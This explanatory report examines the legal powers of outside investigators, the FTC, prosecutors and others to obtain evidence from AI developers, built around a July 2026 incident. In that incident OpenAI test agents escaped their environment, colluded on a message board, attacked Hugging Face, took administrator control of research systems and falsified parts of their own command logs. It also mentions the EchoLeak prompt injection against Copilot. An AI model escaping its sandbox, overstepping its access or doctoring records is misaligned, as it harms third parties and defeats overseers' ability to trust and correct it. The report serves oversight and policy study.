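# Legal authority of outside investigators to examine AI developers after incidents and safety failures

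## What gives an outsider the right to investigate an AI developer?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When one of their systems causes harm or escapes their control, the company itself usually investigates first. An outside investigator is any person or body that examines the developer but is not part of it, such as a nonprofit research group, a federal agency, a state attorney general or the opposing side in a lawsuit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Much of the evidence about why they did so was on OpenAI's own computers.

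United States law gives the public no general right to inspect such evidence. A company can refuse a request from a researcher, or from a government official without legal authority for it. Anyone who wants more than the developer has published needs authority from one of four sources.

| Source of authority | What the outsider can demand | Who enforces the demand | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
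| The developer's consent | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Nobody | No legal penalty; perhaps some public trust |
| A contract or settlement | What the terms list | The other party, through a court | Damages or a lost contract; civil penalties if the settlement is a federal agency's order |
| A statute | Documents, testimony or written answers, within the statute's limits | Usually the agency, through a court | Often nothing until a court orders compliance; some statutes add daily penalties |
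| A court order | Evidence that bears on the case | The judge | Fines or jail for contempt of court |

### How the four sources work

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI use only public information and products. When a developer does open its non-public records, it typically does so under a one-off agreement whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, examined the July incident on OpenAI's premises under such an agreement. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI set the range of dates in scope and could redact non-public information. A developer can legally decline such a visit.

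A developer can also agree to outside scrutiny in advance. A large customer or an insurer might bargain for a right to inspect, and the federal government can write conditions into its software purchasing contracts. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, thought it reasonably likely that officials would use contract conditions for AI oversight. But usually only the parties can enforce a private contract, so a customer could choose not to demand the logs in order to keep a good price, and the public would have no say.

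A settlement with a government agency is harder to ignore. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. According to the FTC (2025), a company it has charged can settle without admitting liability by accepting a final order and giving up its right to challenge that order in court. If the order requires outside inspections, the company has to let the inspectors in. A federal district court can impose a civil penalty for each violation of the order.

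Statutes matter most when the developer hasn't agreed to any outside investigation. A legislature can authorize an official to issue compulsory process, meaning a legal demand that a court can enforce. The FTC, for example, can issue subpoenas for testimony or existing documents, and civil investigative demands that can also require written answers and physical objects. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order a company to report in writing on its organization, conduct and practices, even for a general study with no suspected violation. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel a demand, and the FTC says it routinely works with recipients to narrow or defer requests.

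If the company still refuses, the agency cannot fine it or jail anyone and has to go to a federal court. *Proposed Legislation to Grant Additional Power to The President's Commission* (1983), a formal opinion by Department of Justice lawyers, reads an 1894 Supreme Court case, *ICC v. Brimson*, to say that only a court may punish a person for disobeying an agency's subpoena. The lawyers acknowledged that the passage was dictum, a remark the Court did not need in order to decide the case. But Congress had never tested it by letting a federal agency enforce its own subpoenas, although some states had given their agencies that power. Congress itself is an exception to the rule because it has its own contempt power.

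Enforcement therefore tends to take two steps. A judge first orders the company to comply. The company risks punishment for contempt, decided in a second proceeding, only if it ignores that order. For a company with good lawyers, the first refusal costs mainly legal fees and delays the investigation. Section 6(b) orders are tougher because the company owes a penalty for each day it fails to comply, starting thirty days after the FTC sends a notice of default.

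The authority can also come from a court. Any party to a civil lawsuit may request a subpoena, so a person who sues over an injury from a chatbot can seek the developer's records without an agency's help. In a criminal case, a judge can issue a search warrant, which lets investigators take evidence instead of asking for it.

### The evidence an investigator needs

These legal tools grew up around paper files and witnesses. An AI investigation needs both, and some stranger things too.

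Investigators first need logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask developers to record everything that goes into and comes out of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by acting on its surroundings. This includes the user's request, the web pages the agent read, the commands it issued and the reasoning the model wrote out along the way, though this written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. It also includes the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software, such as filters that screen for malicious text.

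Developers keep logs for a limited time. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored none of this data unless the law required it. An investigator who demands logs in the sixth week after an incident may find that the developer has already deleted the ordinary record of the session.

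An investigator also needs a way to run the same version of the model under the same settings, to see whether the behavior recurs and what sets it off. This does not necessarily require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that are fixed by training and determine how the model behaves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants to search the training data, which could show whether similar misbehavior occurred during training. For the deepest inquiries, METR proposes ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and measure what changes. It also proposes interviewing staff, since files may not show why someone switched off a safeguard. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

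In 2025, security researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant leak confidential data, a flaw known as EchoLeak. Working from public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could identify roughly what contributed to the flaw, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a legitimate request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. The two faults probably need different fixes, and the logs that might distinguish them were not public.

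The last requirement is freedom to publish, and investigators with stronger legal powers do not always have more of it. The FTC generally keeps its investigations confidential until it files a complaint, though it may release some of what it has gathered when that serves the public interest. METR had no power to compel anything, yet it published a long report within seven weeks of the incident, subject to OpenAI's redactions.

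### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Researchers grade access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, though they disagree about grey-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines black-box access as sending the model queries and reading its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal activity and the ability to train it further on the tester's own data. White-box access gives full access to the internals. The paper notes that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a particular trigger. Deeper access may also let testers work out the developer's trade secrets, such as the model's design.

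*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) covers investigations after the fact and defines each grade of access by the evidence the investigator can obtain. A grey-box investigator has the logs, the standing instructions to the model and the record of the agent's actions, but nothing from inside the model. A white-box investigator has the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer produced them. This usage suits incident work better because what happened during the incident matters as much as what the model is like in general.

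Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented case. A financial firm uses another company's AI model as an assistant, and the assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's maker has white-box access and traces the behavior to tampered training examples with high confidence. The firm has grey-box access. It can show that a suspicious entry in the assistant's reference documents does not reproduce the behavior by itself, and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. Together, these findings support a conclusion of medium confidence. An outside regulator sees only the assistant's outputs. It can use a substitute model to demonstrate a harmful pattern, but cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or in what someone fed to it. The regulator then learns that the maker has updated the model, so it can no longer test the version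 that did the harm. They want developers to be able to supply a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties a behavior to the exact model version and settings behind it.

Nobody has yet tried the framework across a body of real investigations, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves treat white-box techniques as indicators that are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. In the example, the only party with high confidence is also the company with the most to lose from the answer.

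Their ranking of evidence by how fast it decays matters legally because a subpoena can take months to enforce. The contents of the chips' working memory may vanish within a single request. The full text in the model's context when it acted is usually lost too unless someone logged it. Weights and training data are far more stable and normally stay with the developer. A slow subpoena can still obtain them if the developer has kept them, but it cannot recover evidence that nobody recorded.

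Compulsory process can also give a regulator more than black-box access to a company's model, though perhaps not full access. The FTC's overview of its powers lists the power to compel documents, testimony, written answers and physical objects. It lists no power to run new experiments on a company's model, which would create evidence that did not exist before.

### Investigating, auditing, prosecuting and judging

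Investigators try to find out what happened in a particular case and why. Auditors check a company against a standard, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third parties using non-public information to rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Their proposal includes new reviews after serious incidents, so auditing and investigation overlap. Prosecuting means bringing charges under a law, and adjudicating means deciding with binding effect whether the charges hold.

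In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) divide auditing into designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it, and ask who should do each. After comparing nine existing regimes, in fields such as aviation and finance, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in grey-box and white-box testing of models, and that private firms handle much of the rest under public oversight. They based this recommendation on how well each kind of auditor fits the risks, because they did not measure whether the nine regimes worked.

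A single agency can combine several of these roles. At the FTC, staff investigate, the commissioners issue a complaint, and staff then prosecute the case before an administrative law judge, an agency official who holds a hearing much like a trial. The commissioners also hear any appeal, and a company that loses there can go to a federal court of appeals.

The Constitution requires more procedural protections when a government body judges people than when it only finds facts. In 1959 the federal Commission on Civil Rights summoned Louisiana voting registrars to a hearing after some 67 complaints that Black citizens had lost their right to vote. It would not name the people who had complained or let the registrars cross-examine witnesses. The registrars sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Hannah v. Larche* (1960) that these rules did not violate due process, the constitutional guarantee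 of fair procedure, because the commission only investigated and did not adjudicate.

*Jenkins v. McKeithen* (1969) reached the opposite result. It concerned a state commission that allegedly made findings of criminal guilt. The lead opinion of the U.S. Supreme Court said that such a body must let the people it investigates confront and cross-examine the witnesses against them. On this reasoning, a government panel can use fairly simple procedures if it reports how an AI model got out of its test environment, but probably not if it pronounces the developer guilty of an offense. Neither case restricts a private group such as METR when it acts only by invitation, because due process binds governments.

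The Justice Department's 1983 opinion made a similar distinction. President Reagan had set up an advisory commission on organized crime, whose members included a federal judge, two members of Congress and many private citizens. The department's lawyers saw no constitutional obstacle to giving it subpoena power, because a body that can only gather information and report cannot use what it learns to change anyone's rights. They advised against letting it punish people for contempt. The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts.

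### The branches of government and the Appointments Clause

The US Constitution divides federal power among three branches. Congress, made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate, writes the laws. The president heads the executive branch, whose departments and agencies carry out those laws, and the courts decide disputes. Each state also has its own government, with a legislature, courts, and an attorney general who can enforce state law against companies doing business there.

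The Department of Justice concluded that subpoena power belongs to no particular branch of the federal government, which is why Congress has been able to give it to so many different bodies. The Constitution's Appointments Clause (Article II, section 2, clause 2) separately regulates how the people who exercise federal power are chosen. Under the clause, as reproduced by the University of Chicago Press, the president nominates ambassadors, Supreme Court justices and "all other Officers of the United States" whose posts are established by law, and appoints them with the Senate's consent. FindLaw's *The Appointments Clause* divides this process into nomination by the president, confirmation by the Senate and appointment.

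The clause also lets Congress pass a law allowing the president alone, a court or the head of a department to appoint "inferior Officers" without a Senate vote. Congress cannot give this power to itself, a state governor or a private organization, because the clause names none of them. State officials are not covered, since the clause applies only to officers of the United States. It defines neither "officer" nor "inferior," so the courts have had to work out which federal investigators it covers.

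## What can investigators do when the developer invites them in?

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet. It says in its technical report that it had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents began leaving one another messages on an internal OpenAI service, got onto the internet and found login credentials that other people had exposed there. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

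METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible, and most of the attackers seem to have been looking for clues about the program that scored the test. About 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its hacking filters off.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the incident until July 20, a day after an alert about agents that had gained administrator-level control over parts of its research systems. It told the public on July 21. There had been earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent break the rules by using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, on-call staff traced another alert to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not have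 to stop.

### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let in three researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, what reasoning they wrote out, whether they concealed anything, how far they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

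The dates OpenAI set, June 26 to July 13, left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and its planned fixes.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. It needed the models because the evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people could not read all that in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Greenblatt jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation." METR found that the model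 made errors which the researchers missed for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first gave the researchers about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, and finally the full message board late on the last day. In its first draft, METR warned that it could not draw confident conclusions. On a second visit, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and found that METR's transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

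OpenAI then invited the team back a third time and gave it a much fuller set, selected with a simple search that METR could check. The researchers could now trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them. From the new material, METR also learned for the first time that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts.

METR had no legal means of getting the missing transcripts. But it could measure the gap and tell OpenAI that the published report would describe it, which probably helped.

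METR's access was still incomplete. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times. METR also could not run the research model that drove the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may well have been the safe choice, but it prevented METR from testing whether the behavior would recur.

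OpenAI's right to redact did not cover METR's description of the general scope and terms of the visit. But OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the models' written reasoning. METR's report opens by stating that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those noted. Readers cannot check this themselves, but METR had seen what OpenAI removed.

### The legal position of an invited investigator

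METR could not issue subpoenas, search OpenAI's systems directly, or order OpenAI to preserve anything. OpenAI says it copied the message board on July 20, nine days before its agreement with METR. By then, agents had gained permissions that might have let them alter the messages. METR thought serious tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out.

Invited investigators also accept limits on what they can take away and repeat. The three researchers could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. The morning after the first visit, OpenAI sent their half-written draft to their outside accounts. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how the group sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. An investigator who breaks a confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit and probably won't get another invitation.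 Unless the agreement says otherwise, the developer can ask investigators to leave at any time.

The Appointments Clause does not apply to METR's researchers because they hold no federal position and exercise no power under federal law. The company under investigation can choose them, and neither the president nor the Senate has any part in the choice.

Invited investigators cannot protect the employees who help them, either. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason but provided no details and put nothing in writing. Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, said the company told him he had been talking too much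 to outside safety groups, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also denies firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but OpenAI's staff may be more careful about what they say to the next team it invites in.

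### Was the inquiry independent?

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI with bringing in some of the most respected researchers in the field, but object that a company with so much at stake chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, one of the two organizations that took part in the inquiry. He told The Indian Express that it covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts." He thinks the compromise of OpenAI's own systems is probably more informative about how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem.

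Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that outsiders can get access to AI companies because they can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also guard their intellectual property. Calls for a federal accident board for AI make similar comparisons. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) mainly criticizes later assessments at OpenAI, but the summer inquiry would also fail its test for independence, which is that the company does not have the final say on much of what the investigators examine.

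METR replies that it stands by its substantive conclusions. But it acknowledges in a footnote to its report that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that the researchers knew the report might discourage other developers from inviting in outside investigators. It says these concerns affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR and Redwood nevertheless describe the exercise as an excellent precedent for investigating such incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson also called it an important precedent and said the company would use what it had learned to better support future independent investigations. Cotra agrees with the critics that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily.

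The critics are right about the scope, and METR says much the same in its own report. The report is good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but it offers almost no evidence on whether OpenAI handled the incident well, because OpenAI did not agree to let METR examine that question.

Consent got the researchers in eight days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. A contested subpoena would probably have taken far longer to produce anything, though nobody knows how quickly OpenAI would have answered one. The company also gave help that an ordinary demand for documents would not have secured. Nine of its researchers answered questions at some length during an emergency. OpenAI raised the team's limit on analysis from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute, and it supplied versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that had been blocking the work.

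### Hired firms and attorney-client privilege

According to its technical report, OpenAI also hired outside lawyers and "third-party experts retained to assist counsel," including the security company CrowdStrike. Firms like these may see more than an invited nonprofit does, but the developer pays them, sets their task and normally decides whether anyone else will read their findings.

The phrase "to assist counsel" matters because of attorney-client privilege. Under this rule, courts generally will not force a client or its lawyer to reveal confidential communications made to get legal advice. The privilege can extend to an expert the lawyer hires to help give that advice. A company that runs its investigation through lawyers can therefore try to keep interview notes and draft findings from regulators and people who sue it. The privilege belongs to the company, so a security firm that disagrees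 with its client cannot simply publish its findings.

Privilege covers communications but not the facts in them, so OpenAI could not shield a server log from a court by emailing it to its lawyers. A court can also reject a privilege claim if the expert was doing ordinary security work. Someone suing OpenAI could point out that the technical report also says CrowdStrike and other advisers checked key findings and helped update technology and policies, which sounds like work a company would want done even if no lawsuit were possible.

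A company that voluntarily shows a privileged memo to an outsider can lose the privilege, so it has a reason to keep invited investigators such as METR out of its lawyers' files, even when the files contain nothing embarrassing.

### METR's root-cause proposal

METR had described a much larger investigation the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The investigators would have access to the models, training data and staff, and would ask whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular rounds of training had reinforced the behavior, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

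METR has reason to think developers need a routine for this. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and made-up results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all contributed internal models and non-public information to the report.

At OpenAI, METR could ask most of its questions about what the agents had done, but the agreement did not cover how training had produced the behavior or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Those questions matter most for preventing the next incident, and they are also the ones that would require a developer to give investigators access to its training data, which it may regard as a trade secret.

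### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more permanent arrangement. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, he suggested in an essay that AI companies host "embedded evaluators," outsiders who would work there much as employees do. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar pledge on September 12.

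Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the contract talks who said that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text of reports. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

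Later in October, Anthropic gave METR terms much closer to Amodei's proposal. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The table gives some of the terms, as described in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
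|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto over findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | A review of one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
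| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the government inspectors who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank cannot remove its inspectors. Financial ties are another problem. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such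 commercial ties. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but it has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds.

OpenAI's agreements drew more criticism. In a blog post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use," such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, which falls short of full employee access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment, which covers a single large training run, is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI will select which employees Apollo can interview. Apollo cannot publish what those employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

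The three researchers OpenAI had fired see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. thezvi welcomes the work but agrees that it falls well short of employee-level access, and notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

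## Which federal agencies can compel an AI developer to hand over evidence?

A federal agency can compel an AI developer to hand over evidence only if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. No agency is specifically responsible for finding out why an AI system got out of control, but several can demand evidence about such an incident if it also involves a subject under their authority.

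| Federal body | What it may investigate | How it compels evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive practices; business conduct more generally in a section 6(b) study | Civil investigative demands; orders to report in writing |
| Justice Department, including the FBI | Federal crimes such as hacking | Grand jury subpoenas; search warrants |
| Commerce Department | Exports of controlled technology; industries that matter to national defense | Subpoenas; compulsory surveys |
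| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Fraud on investors and other breaches of securities law | Subpoenas |
| Commerce's AI testing center (CAISSI) | Risks of AI models, mainly to national security | It has no such power and relies on agreements |

### How an FTC demand works

The FTC relies on civil investigative demands in consumer protection cases. Section 20 of the FTC Act (*Civil investigative demands* in the U.S. Code) lets the agency send one to anyone who may have relevant documents, objects or information, whether or not it suspects them of wrongdoing.

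The FTC's commissioners first adopt a resolution that describes the subject of the investigation and authorizes compulsory process. A commissioner must then sign each demand, which the FTC cannot delegate to its staff. The demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that conduct may have broken. A resolution can be very broad. In November 2023 the commissioners adopted one that covered AI products and services for ten years, so the 2026 demands may not have needed a new vote.

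The FTC next serves the demand on the company and sets a date for the answer. The company's lawyers have two weeks to meet FTC staff and discuss any problems. A company that still objects can file a petition to quash, which asks the FTC to cancel or limit the demand. It must file within twenty days of service or by the date for the answer, whichever comes first. The commissioners decide the petition themselves, normally within forty days. The FTC publishes both the petition and the ruling, which gives a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet a reason not to file one.

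If the company loses and still refuses, the FTC can ask a federal district court to enforce the demand. The company can raise its objections again before the judge and then appeal. In the meantime, anyone who destroys records to obstruct the investigation faces up to twenty years in prison, even if no court has yet ordered the company to produce them.

Section 6(b) studies suit broader questions. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. Its staff published a report about a year later. The FTC (2025) also ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers. It could similarly ask every frontier developer to list each time an agent had left its test environment. But the developers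 would write the answers themselves, and a study that began after an incident would probably finish too late to guide the response.

### The 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC opened its current investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that it began before July 21, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure cannot have prompted it. However, Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) traces the investigation to incidents that companies have reported since July.

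The FTC confirmed the investigation on September 30. A senior official told Reuters that it covered the whole industry, including METR. Reuters called it the first official US enforcement action over AI agents that had gotten out of control.

On October 14 the FTC sent demands of more than fifty pages each to Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Curi's source also said that the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later.

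The first known demands for testimony followed on October 26. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC sent them to Anthropic executives and said, without naming anyone, that people at other AI companies had received them too. The same day, Anthropic filed its plan to sell shares to the public and told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. As of November 4, according to Infobae, the FTC had given no date for the testimony and taken no formal action against either company.

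*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes METR as one of the organizations under investigation, but METR may be more useful to the FTC as a witness. The FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices covers companies organized for profit, so the FTC might not be able to sue a nonprofit like METR. It can still demand METR's evidence under section 20, and a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI would not normally excuse METR from answering. METR's notes and correspondence could show, for example, how OpenAI chose the incomplete set of transcripts it first supplied. If the FTC asks for these records, developers will have one more reason to limit what invited investigators take away.

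### The limit of the FTC's mandate

In a consumer protection case, the FTC's civil investigative demands must concern unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

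The request for marketing materials fits the rule on deception, because the FTC can compare what OpenAI told customers about its safeguards with what its staff did, such as advising in June that ExploitGym did not have to stop. The rule on unfairness could cover weak safeguards that exposed other people's data. The FTC also acts against companies that fail to disclose data breaches, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thinks this authority could apply to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*.

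None of these theories depends on why a model's training led it to attack another company. The FTC can investigate the cause to judge whether the developer took reasonable care, but it can stop once it has enough to bring, settle or drop a case, even if the cause is still unknown. Some dangerous incidents may not involve a violation at all. For example, the compromise of OpenAI's own research systems may not have injured any consumers.

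Ferguson himself once argued for a narrow reading of the law. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes Ferguson's dissent in the 2024 case of Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He objected to punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general tool, and said that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI can cite the dissent and the cancellation if the FTC sues them. Both would help them less against a demand for documents, because courts usually enforce such demands without first deciding whether the company broke the law.

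### Grand juries and search warrants

Federal prosecutors have stronger tools because they can work with a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens that decides whether to bring serious charges and can subpoena documents and witnesses. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a judge should reject a relevance objection unless there is no reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation. A judge can still block a subpoena for other reasons, such as when the prosecutor behind it was not validly appointed.

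A search warrant gives the company less control over what investigators collect. To get one, investigators must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that someone committed a crime and that the evidence is in a particular place. They can then seize or copy the company's servers. FBI agents would decide what to take within the warrant's terms, whereas OpenAI selected the transcripts for METR.

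It is difficult to identify a crime to charge. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorization. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) points out that nobody at OpenAI or any other developer told the agents to break into anything. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not look to the current law for a charge over these hacks.

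Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argues, however, that only the first company to suffer such an escape could claim not to know that its models might do this. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the July incident would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. But this assumes that an AI agent, like an employee, can form a criminal intention for which the company may be held responsible. A prosecutor would have to prove that, and no court has decided whether an AI agent can form such an intention.

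Kajunju's argument applies better to future cases than to the July attack, though a prosecutor would want to know who at OpenAI had learned of the warning sign in May.

A grand jury can investigate intent even when it is uncertain, but that uncertainty could make a search warrant hard to get. The government has shown limited interest in using either. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reported on September 24 that the FBI had announced no investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should go after people who build models in order to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who violated criminal law. An investigation could already be under way without public knowledge, because prosecutors and grand jurors generally have to keep grand jury evidence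 secret. If they brought no charges, their findings might never become public.

### The Commerce Department and the SEC

The Commerce Department can demand information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure what it needs for national defense. As Bullock and colleagues explain, section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act, and presidents have delegated this power to Commerce. The department has mostly used it to survey industries, but President Biden's 2023 order on AI apparently relied on this power to require developers to report how they trained their most powerful models, how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests.

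Critics objected that the act concerns production and gives no power to restrict an industry. Bullock and colleagues found this argument dubious, though no court had ruled on it when they wrote. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, which ended the reporting program but did not change section 705. The act was due to expire in September 2025, so a new demand would depend on Congress having renewed it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that defense officials threatened in February 2026 to invoke the act to give the military more authority over how it used Anthropic's products, so they evidently still considered it usable.

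The statutory definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department could therefore plausibly justify investigating an AI agent that broke into a power company, but it would struggle to justify investigating one that gave a teenager harmful advice.

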